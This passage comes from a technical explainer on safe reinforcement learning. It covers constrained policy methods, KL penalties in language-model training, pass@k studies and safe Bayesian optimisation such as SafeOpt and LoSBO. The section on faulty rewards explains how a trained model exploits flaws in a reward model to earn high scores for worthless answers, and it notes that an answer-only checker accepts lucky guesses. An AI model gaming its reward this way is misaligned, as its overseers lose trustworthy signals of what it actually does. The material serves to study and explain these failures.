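They compared CPO with *Lagrangian* versions of TRPO and PPO. The Lagrangian versions subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below it. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1 on every measure.

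| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no cost limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no cost limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO kept most of the reward, but its excess over the cost limit was 59% of the excess of a learner that ignored cost. The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit and earned a quarter to a third of the reward. On the four-legged robot, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than ordinary PPO did, while the Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but earned almost no reward.

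Ray and colleagues blame CPO's failure on approximation errors, and they note that the result contradicts the earlier paper, which Achiam also co-wrote. Their experiments differed somewhat from the original ones. They left out a learned predictor of failure that had given CPO a margin of safety in most of the original experiments, and they tuned every method by hand. But the theory had always allowed large violations, and the harder environments produced them. Later constrained methods try to reduce these violations.

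Even a robot that always stayed within the limit of 25 unsafe contacts per episode could have had 250,000 of them over 10 million training steps. Ray and colleagues observe that learners of this kind must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

### Local optima and rare disasters

Small steps can leave a learner at a local optimum. Suppose the scores in the example of the two bends were reversed, so that taking one bend at speed loses a point and taking both at speed gains 10. The surrogate would then predict a loss of 2p, so the robot would keep driving slowly. The policy would improve if p exceeded one in six, but any smaller step would make it worse.

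A learner can also get stuck where there is no slope to follow. Kakade and Langford describe a corridor of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A learner that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then it has no evidence that any action is better than another. Starting trials from many states avoids this, provided the learner can restart. The guarantee on the final policy also depends on where those trials start. If the share of time the best policy spends in some state is 100 times the share of trials that start there, the guarantee becomes up to 100 times weaker.

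Progress can be slow even without such obstacles. Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021) note that methods of this kind are more stable because they take small steps and use data from the current policy, but that both properties also make them slow and wasteful of data. Each update needs new trials, which is a serious drawback if every trial runs on a physical machine.

Limiting the policy's change also doesn't limit the harm that one action can do. Suppose the old policy never drove off a cliff and the new one does so with probability 0.0099 whenever it is near the edge, about the risk the delivery robot took on each trip through the crowd. The KL divergence there is just under TRPO's usual limit of 0.01, so the update is allowed. TRPO limits only the average divergence over states, so the policy could change much more in a rare state. If the edge accounts for 1% of the states visited and the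 policy stays the same elsewhere, the new policy could drive off 63% of the time it gets there.

In principle, the TRPO bound accounts for such an action through ε, the largest absolute advantage. If the robot normally earns 1 point per step and a fall ends all its rewards, the advantage of driving off is about −100. C then rises from 39,600 to nearly four million, which shrinks the permitted step a hundredfold. But a robot that has never fallen can estimate ε only from milder mistakes, so it would calculate a trust region that is far too large.

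## What does staying close to a starting language model preserve, and what does it cost?

Trust regions don't stop small updates from adding up, so developers often penalise a language model's KL divergence from a fixed *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The learner then maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model),

where β is the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training program lowers each answer's reward by β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's current probability divided by its reference probability. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the logarithm is about 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points.

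### The best policy under a penalty

Take a single question and treat each complete answer y as one choice. Let p(y) be its probability under the reference model and r(y) its reward. Multiply every p(y) by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the sum Z of these products so that the results add up to 1. Call the resulting policy q. For any policy π, the learner's objective equals

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from q).

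The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals q and negative otherwise, so q is the best policy.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model gives the correct answer with probability one in a million. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000, and the correct answer's probability rises to about 2%. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the probability rises to 99.8%. The results differ so much because the penalty for making the correct answer certain exceeds the reward of 1 at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.05. Certainty requires a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so the penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.1 and 0.69 at β = 0.05.

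An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's softmax normally gives every possible answer some positive probability. In practice, though, many correct answers are so rare that a learner never samples them.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1, so the chance of solving the question within any given number of attempts cannot fall. If a real model loses correct answers during training, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as limited sampling or a network that shares its parameters across questions.

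### Closeness and forgetting

A model that stays close to its starting version tends to forget less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can, then tested each model on tasks unrelated to its training. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

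These reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, but they stayed close to the starting model because the learner could reinforce only answers it already produced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which takes its samples from a fixed dataset, with reinforcement learning, which takes them from the model's own policy.

Shenfeld and colleagues examined this in a small network that labels pictures of digits, where any even digit counts as a correct label for an even digit. Suppose the network, shown a 4, answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. The always-correct policy nearest to the original, measured by KL divergence, drops the odd digits and keeps the rest in proportion, answering "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25% of the time. Its divergence is 0.22. Training on examples that always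 label the 4 as "8" can also produce a perfect score, but with a divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest always-correct policy.

In this digit task, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the network's weights accounted for only 34% to 58% in the digit task.

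Shenfeld and colleagues checked that distance, not the training method, was responsible by working out the set of correct labels closest to the original network's behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They say they don't know why a larger divergence on a new task disrupts old skills, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

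### When the reward is wrong

A KL penalty also limits the damage from a faulty reward. Many language models learn from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so a language model trained hard enough to maximise its scores will find answers that it rates too highly, a problem called *over-optimisation*.

The formula for the best policy shows how loosening the penalty, by lowering β, can first help and then hurt. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores it 1. One time in a million, the reference model gives a worthless answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 1.5. All other answers score 0. The best policy gives the good answer 23% of the time with β = 1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.1. That share falls to 82% at β = 0.05 and to less than 1%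 at β = 0.03, where the policy gives the worthless answer almost every time.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a policy was optimised against a small model, its score from the large model first rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting policy.

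The penalty doesn't distinguish a rare exploit from a rare correct answer. Setting β to 0.05, which raised the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to 99.8%, also raises the probability of the worthless answer from one in a million to 18%.

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. This narrows the gap between the reward and what people want, although a program that checks only final answers still accepts a lucky guess. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest questions in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A trained model had answered six of these questions correctly, but it had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on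 only four of them.

Some developers have dropped the penalty because they are less worried about a faulty reward. DAPO, a training recipe published in 2025, removes it and also raises PPO's upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. Yue and colleagues followed DAPO in leaving the penalty out of their controlled experiments, to avoid constraining what the model could learn.

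### Can training take a model beyond its starting point?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 1%. Its average pass@1 is 25.5%, and its average pass@256 is about 96%, because 256 attempts will probably include a solution to the harder problem. If training raises the 50% success rate to 99% and cuts the 1% rate to 0.01%, average pass@1 nearly doubles, but average pass@256 falls to about 51%.

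Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a starting model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could.

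The main opposing evidence came from ProRL, a 2025 method for unusually long training runs. The ProRL paper argued that the pattern appears mainly in areas where the starting model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add substantial new ability elsewhere. The method used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with the current one.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested this by recording which questions each model solved before and after training. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and between 1,024 and 16,384 at each of the other questions. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but did not solve 175 that the starting model had solved. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the questions within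 8,192 attempts, and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%.

ProRL did extend what the model could solve on a few tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including a graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues show. On another graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. That is a large improvement for a user who wants one answer, even if the trained model solves nothing that the starting model couldn't solve with enough attempts.

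Each of the other models Wu and colleagues tested also lost more questions in total than it gained, though sometimes only slightly more. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 questions, lost 23 and kept more than 2,400.

Whether researchers can claim that a problem was beyond the starting model depends on how many attempts they allowed. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is, with 95% confidence, below about 0.037%, or one in 2,700. The true chance might be zero, or it might be one in 3,000.

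Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, report a clearer gain. They used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely found within 1,024. The shortcuts it learned also worked on a type of circuit for which training had never required them. In their experiments, such strategies emerged only if earlier training had organised basic skills into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress. On this account, reinforcement learning builds a new, reliable higher-level method from skills the starting model already has.

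### What sets the limit

The KL penalty can't be the main reason that trained models lose coverage, since the controlled models of Yue and colleagues were trained without one and still fell behind their starting model. But a penalty can make the loss worse. When they added one with a strength of β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 dropped a lot. The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this. At that strength, the ideal policy could make an answer with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ almost certain, and it would never be less likely than the starting model to solve a question. The harm must come from how the penalty affects actual training, which the experiment doesn't explain.

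Sampling is often a tighter limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that under GRPO the hardest problems often add nothing to the reward-driven part of an update, because every sampled answer fails, so none scores above the group's average.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in 2,700 attempts and training samples eight answers at a time. On average, it will take about 340 groups of eight to get one with a correct answer. The penalty for moving away from the starting model would not prevent it from learning the solution, since at β = 0.1 the policy that best balances reward against the penalty would solve the problem 89% of the time. Sampling more answers helps, but Yue and colleagues found that going from 8 answers per question to 32 improved pass@k only slightly.

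Cai and colleagues tried to get past this limit with a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability. They selected ten problems just within that edge and ten just beyond it, and trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning to a range of problems, making sure to include enough that the model could sometimes solve. The table gives the average change in pass@256 from the starting model, in percentage points, over three sets of mathematics problems.

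| Starting model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With teaching and selected problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, but one model gained a lot and another lost a lot. The same method can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the starting model. The full method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average. The newly trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed every attempt, but they failed on 38 problems that their starting models had solved. Because Cai and colleagues changed both the teaching and the choice of problems, their main comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

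Other evidence also suggests that outside examples can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its starting version at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DAPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO copy solved 41% and the supervised copy 36%. With 256 attempts, the supervised copy solved 67%, the starting model 63% and the DAPO copy 55%.

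This finding seems to conflict with the forgetting result because the two studies measured different things. Shenfeld and colleagues tested skills unrelated to the training task, which reinforcement learning preserved better. Wu and colleagues counted how many problems a model could still solve in the subject it was training on, where reinforcement learning had narrowed the model's answers too much.

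Longer training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu and colleagues followed another model through 300 steps of DAPO. Its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88% to just under 80%, mostly in the second half of the run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that performance sometimes plateaued or dropped suddenly when a run with a KL penalty was extended. Resetting the reference model and the optimiser's state restored stability and allowed further progress.

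Each reset of the reference also lets the model move further from its original version, and weakens the protection against a flawed reward in the same proportion. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy raises the one-in-a-million correct answer to about 2%. If that policy becomes the new reference, a second stage at the same β raises the answer from 2% to 99.8%, just as a single stage at β = 0.05 would.

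These comparisons involve models with at most 32 billion parameters and particular training recipes, so they don't establish a general limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

### Limiting edits to an agent's instructions

Developers can also change an agent's behaviour by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a limited step to a *skill*, a short document of procedures and advice that an agent reads before starting a task.

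In SkillOpt, the agent attempts a batch of tasks with the current skill document. A second language model uses the scored attempts to propose additions, deletions and replacements. It ranks these edits and applies only the best few, up to an *edit budget* that starts at four by default and later shrinks to two. The agent then tries the revised document on separate validation tasks, and SkillOpt keeps the revision only if it scores strictly higher than the current one. SkillOpt also records rejected edits so the second model can avoid proposing them again. With the language model GPT-5.5, the average score over six sets of tasks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3% with SkillOpt.

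The tests of the edit budget are much less decisive. Yang and colleagues tried budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and found no clear trend. A budget of 8 scored lowest on spreadsheet tasks, at 73.6% against about 78% for the others, but highest on mathematics, at 66.9%. In a separate comparison, the default budget beat having no budget on all three sets of tasks, by 2.5, 1.8 and 4 percentage points. But the default scored 61.3% on mathematics in that comparison and 56.5% in the first one, and this 4.8-point gap is larger than any of the gains attributed to having a budget.

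The budget may matter so little because the validation test can reject a harmful rewrite of any size. Another part of the method had a far larger effect on spreadsheet tasks. When Yang and colleagues removed the component that compares results across longer stretches of training, along with the notes it keeps for later edits, the score fell from 77.5% to 55%.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives somewhat better evidence for an edit budget. Its system rewrites the instructions of two agents in turn, a solver that does the tasks and a grader that scores the results. In three runs of each setting on financial research questions, the solver scored 96.5% with a budget that shrank from four edits to two, and 95.7% with either twice that budget or no budget.

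The grader benefited more. Its agreement with a trusted evaluator was 67.9% before training, and it rose to 75.0% with the smaller budget and 74.2% with the larger one. Without a budget, it ended at 67.2%. The results without a budget also varied more between runs, so three runs are too few to determine the size of the effect. The budget did not apply to each agent's first revision, and later revisions could contain up to twice the permitted number of edits if an attempt to shorten them failed.

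An edit budget is also a cruder limit than a KL penalty, because it limits the number of changes to the text rather than how much the agent's behaviour changes. In DUET's prompts, one edit is any unbroken block of changed text, whatever its length. A single new line telling a spreadsheet agent to save over the original file would fit within the smallest budget. SkillOpt's validation test would reject that line only if it failed to raise the score on the validation tasks, and a test that checks only the finished spreadsheet wouldn't detect the loss of the original.

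## How can a learner widen the range of settings it knows to be safe?

A trust region or an edit budget limits how far a learner moves, but even a short move can cross a safety limit. A learner can avoid this if it works out which untested settings are sure to be safe, tests only those, and uses each result to extend the range. Researchers call this *safe Bayesian optimisation*. Its best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. According to Stenger and colleagues, engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, rotary drives and legged robots.

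### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt picks from a finite list of settings with unknown scores, and every setting it tests must score at least h, the safety limit. It starts from at least one setting already known to be safe. In the basic version, a single score measures both performance and safety, while later versions can have several separate safety limits.

The learner models the scores with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which similar settings tend to have similar scores. After each trial, the model gives an estimated score for every setting and a standard deviation, which is larger for settings farther from those already tested. The estimate plus or minus some multiple of the standard deviation forms a *confidence interval*, a range that should contain the true score with high probability.

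SafeOpt then uses the Lipschitz condition to certify nearby settings as safe. If the interval at one setting has a lower end of l, a setting at distance d should score at least l − Ld. SafeOpt adds that setting to the safe set if l − Ld is at least the limit h. For example, if h is 0, L is 1, and the interval at x = 0 runs from 1.5 to 2.5, SafeOpt can certify every setting within 1.5 of x = 0.

Only two kinds of setting in the safe set are worth testing. A *possible maximiser* could still be the best setting, because the upper end of its interval is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set. An *expander* would certify at least one new setting as safe if its true score were at the upper end of its interval. The setting x = 0 is an expander, because a score of 2.5 would certify settings up to 2.5 away. If the interval at x = 1 runs from 0.8 to 3, that setting is a possible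 maximiser, because 3 is above 1.5, the highest lower end in the safe set.

SafeOpt tests whichever of these settings has the widest interval. Here it chooses x = 1 (width 2.2) over x = 0 (width 1). It can stop when every remaining interval is narrower than a chosen error ε, and it returns the setting whose interval has the highest lower end.

A simpler rule than SafeOpt's is to always test the safe setting with the highest upper bound on its score. Sui and colleagues compared the two on 100 random functions. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it ignored low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, even though testing them would have shown that better settings were safe. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable score.

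### What SafeOpt guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds one within ε of the best it can safely reach. Their bound on the number of trials grows with the number of reachable settings and at least quadruples when ε is halved.

The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, the noise in each measurement is bounded, and L is correct. It also needs an upper bound, B, on the *norm* of the score function, which measures how large and rough the function is relative to those the Gaussian process expects. B helps set the width of the confidence intervals. Sui and colleagues also treat the problem as a bandit, so they assume that no trial changes the machine for the next one.

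One test of SafeOpt used ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Over 300 rounds, the learner recommended films that a user had already rated and tried to avoid any rated below the overall average. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's next four choices, including *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, all met the threshold. GP-UCB, a standard method that ignores safety, chose a film below the threshold on its fourth pick, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. Over the whole test, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation.

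A second test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. The learner looked for configurations that strongly activated the leg muscles. It had to avoid weak responses, because bad configurations hinder recovery and are often painful. GP-UCB soon chose configurations whose responses were too weak, while SafeOpt safely explored much of the reachable set. However, Sui and colleagues had fitted the Gaussian process to data from these stimulations, and a therapist starting with a new patient would have no such data.

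### Why SafeOpt stops short of the global optimum

Suppose a machine has one setting, x ≥ 0, with a safety limit of 0 on its score and L = 1. The score is 2 at x = 0 and falls steadily to 0 at x = 4. It is negative between x = 4 and x = 5, then climbs to a peak of 3 at x = 8.

If measurements are exact, the score of 2 at x = 0 shows that every setting up to distance 2 away is safe. The score at x = 2 is 1, which extends the safe set to 3. The score at x = 3 is 0.5, which extends it to 3.5, and the next step extends it to 3.75. The safe set keeps getting closer to 4 but never passes it. SafeOpt therefore never tests x = 8 and returns x = 0, with a score of 2.

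If L is correct, more trials below 4 cannot certify x = 6 as safe. Each score certifies every setting within a certain distance of the one tested, so a trial that certified x = 6 would also certify x = 4.5, which is unsafe. With two or more settings to adjust, the learner can sometimes go around an unsafe region, but it still cannot jump across one.

Noise makes the reachable range smaller. If the learner can measure each score only to within ε, it has to subtract ε from the score before certifying any neighbours. The *reachable set* contains every setting the learner can certify in this way, step by step from its starting point. With ε = 0.1, the expansion in the example stops at x = 3.8, where the score is 0.1.

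Sui and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm that learns scores only to accuracy ε can certify anything beyond this set. For example, the learner can't certify x = 3.9, because its measurements up to 3.8 are also consistent with a function that is 0.1 lower throughout that range. Such a function reaches 0 at 3.8 and could then fall as steeply as L allows, to −0.1 at 3.9. Sui and colleagues therefore judge SafeOpt against the best score in the reachable set, the *reachable optimum*, instead of the global optimum.

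Their argument assumes that the learner judges untested settings only by L. They also describe a variant that certifies a setting if its own confidence interval lies entirely above the limit, even when L alone would not be enough to certify it. This variant can widen the safe range faster and in practice can do without L, but its safety then depends on the Gaussian process being right.

The result also depends on the starting point. From x = 7, where the score is 2, the learner would find the peak at 8. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) gives a learner more starting points by borrowing data. The learner adjusts the tilt of a mobile-phone antenna, and each trial might take up to a day. It looks for another antenna that responded similarly to changes in beam width and adds ten of that antenna's tilt results to its own model. In one simulated example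 that tuned beam width instead, borrowed data let the learner identify three separate safe regions. The method assumes that antennas that respond alike to one parameter also respond alike to another. This held in the simulations, but if it failed on a real network, the learner might classify an unsafe tilt as safe.

### Testing distant settings with a safe controller ready

SafeOpt picks a setting and waits for its score, with no option to stop a trial that is going wrong. Many machines do allow a trial to be stopped, and *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to search beyond the reachable set.

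On the cart and pole, GoSafe would first run SafeOpt from the usual starting position. It would then start trials from other positions, such as with the pole already leaning, to learn which positions its known controllers can recover from. Finally, it would test gains from anywhere in the range and monitor the machine during each trial. If the pole came close to a position from which no known controller could recover, GoSafe would switch to a controller that is safe from the current position.

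If a trial finishes without a switch, GoSafe adds the new gain to the safe set and explores around it. In the one-dimensional example, the learner could test x = 8 without first certifying a path through the unsafe stretch.

GoSafe keeps SafeOpt's smoothness assumptions and extends them to the starting position. It also assumes that the learner can monitor the machine continuously and intervene in time, so it can't be used where harm is immediate or nobody can reverse a trial once it has begun, as with a dose of a drug.

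GoSafe's guarantee of finding the global optimum also requires the best controller to keep the machine, throughout its run, within the region from which GoSafe can learn to recover. If that controller first swings the pole outside the region, GoSafe will interrupt the trial every time and never measure how well it would have ended.

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. They tuned two gains, using 20 trials in the SafeOpt stage and 100 more to learn where the machine could recover. The global stage then found a second safe region, and most trials in that stage ended early when the backup controller took over. The pole never fell, and the best controller in the new region was slightly better than the best one SafeOpt had found.

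In two runs, a method that discourages failures without forbidding them found a similar controller, once after 28 trials with 10 failures and once after 18 trials with 7. This method may be the better choice for a sturdy pendulum, since GoSafe used more than 100 extra trials for a small improvement, but the failures could seriously damage a fragile robot.

### When the smoothness constant is wrong

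These guarantees depend on constants that someone must supply before the first trial. Suppose the learner assumes that L is 1, but the score can fall twice as fast. After measuring a score of 2, the learner will treat settings up to distance 2 as safe, even though the score there could be −2.

Overestimating L keeps the learner safe but can stop it from exploring. If the settings in the one-dimensional example are 0.5 apart, a learner that assumes L = 1 expands its safe set to x = 3.5, while one that assumes L = 4 gets only to x = 0.5.

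The bound B on the norm is even harder to choose, and the resulting intervals can be extremely wide. In Sui and colleagues' formula, the interval extends √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)) standard deviations on each side, where γ measures how much t trials can reveal about the function. At the 20th trial with δ = 0.01, this is more than 360 standard deviations even if γ is only 1.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of used a rule of thumb instead, such as two, three or four standard deviations, which gives up the guarantee. Tighter, computable formulas now exist, but they still need B. Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, running each version 10,000 times on each function. Final performance is the average score of the chosen setting, on a scale where the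 safety limit is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
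| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the rule of thumb, more than a quarter of runs on one function were unsafe, which the average does not show. Using the correct B prevented violations, but it kept nearly a third of runs from starting. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no practical way to work out a value of B from what an engineer is likely to know about a machine.

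Their alternative, LoSBO, certifies settings without using the Gaussian process. It starts from a setting that has already been measured and certifies another if the measured score, minus the largest possible noise and L times the distance between the two settings, is still above the safety limit. For example, if the limit is 0, L is 1 and a measurement of 2 could be off by 0.1, it certifies settings up to distance 1.9. The Gaussian process only decides which safe setting to test next, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. If L and the noise bound are correct, safety is certain, not just highly probable. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore the whole reachable set, though it explored well in the experiments.

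LoSBO's results in the table depend on knowledge an engineer wouldn't have, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%. Estimating L from trials is circular, because those trials would already have to be safe. But L has a plain meaning, so an engineer may be able to judge it from experience. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies LoSBO to a real problem in car control. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on B.

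*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the norm bound B during the search. The method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and sets B near the largest of their norms. In a test with a true norm of 5, it stayed safe and found the optimum, while SafeOpt missed the optimum when it assumed a bound of 25 and made unsafe trials when it assumed 1. In a separate check, the new method underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 functions.

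Their guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. They acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function, so the method replaces a guess about one number with a guess about which functions are likely.

The same paper explains why using a single constant B for the whole range can make a learner far too cautious. Suppose a controller multiplies its error by a at every step. After 100,000 steps, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a is 0.9999 and grows to about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. The score changes most sharply where the machine becomes unstable, where a safe learner should never go. Tokmak and colleagues therefore estimate a separate B for small regions around the tested settings. These local values are often lower, which lets the learner expand the safe range faster.

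*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither B nor L. It draws many functions consistent with the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as the ends of that setting's interval. The functions can include sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz condition rules out. In 20 trials on a real Furuta pendulum, the method improved the controller without a safety violation. However, its guarantee applies to functions drawn from the chosen model, so it doesn't cover a machine that the model describes badly.

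Noise can also violate the assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) extends SafeOpt to noise that varies between settings or occasionally produces very large errors. The method still requires a known norm.

### Tuning many settings at once

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes safe Bayesian optimisation as successful on real machines but limited to a few parameters. One reason is that SafeOpt calculates an interval for every setting on a grid, and the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as in exhaustive search. A coarser grid reduces computation, but the nearest untested setting may then be too far from the tested ones to certify as safe.

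Under LoSBO's simple rule, each measurement certifies a ball of settings around it as safe, so the learner can search inside each ball with an ordinary local method instead of using a grid. Fiedler and colleagues do this in a version for moderately many parameters, which keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee.

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, search along one line at a time. Each line passes through the best setting found so far, and SafeOpt needs only a small grid to search it. They used this method to tune up to 40 parameters of the Swiss free-electron laser, which produces X-ray pulses, while keeping electron losses below a safety limit. One measurement there takes less than a second, so the learner could run far more trials than is possible on most machines.

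Searching along lines makes each choice easier to compute, but finding the global optimum can still take a huge number of trials. Even without safety limits, halving Kirschner and colleagues' error bound for random lines takes 32 times as many lines when 11 parameters affect the score, and about 1,000 times as many when 21 do. Progress is much faster once the learner is near a local optimum.

Some methods relax the safety requirement to search more widely. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) uses a more optimistic test of safety, which lets the learner search several separate safe regions. Its guarantee covers each trial individually, whereas SafeOpt's covers the whole run. Small risks in each trial can therefore add up over a long search, as they did for the delivery robot.

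In *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Jing, Fan and colleagues (2026) give up on finding the global optimum. They prove that their method approaches a point that meets the standard conditions for a local optimum under constraints. The rate depends only polynomially on the number of parameters, whereas guarantees for global search typically worsen exponentially. The method outperformed its competitors on problems with up to 100 parameters, but it can break the constraints during the search, so it suits simulators and machines that can survive a failed trial.

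## How can a learner explore when its actions change its situation?

SafeOpt can test any setting it has certified as safe, whatever it tested before. A rover on another planet can only drive to a neighbouring square, so each move changes which squares it can reach next. Before entering a new square, it needs a safe route there and back, and evidence that the square itself is safe.

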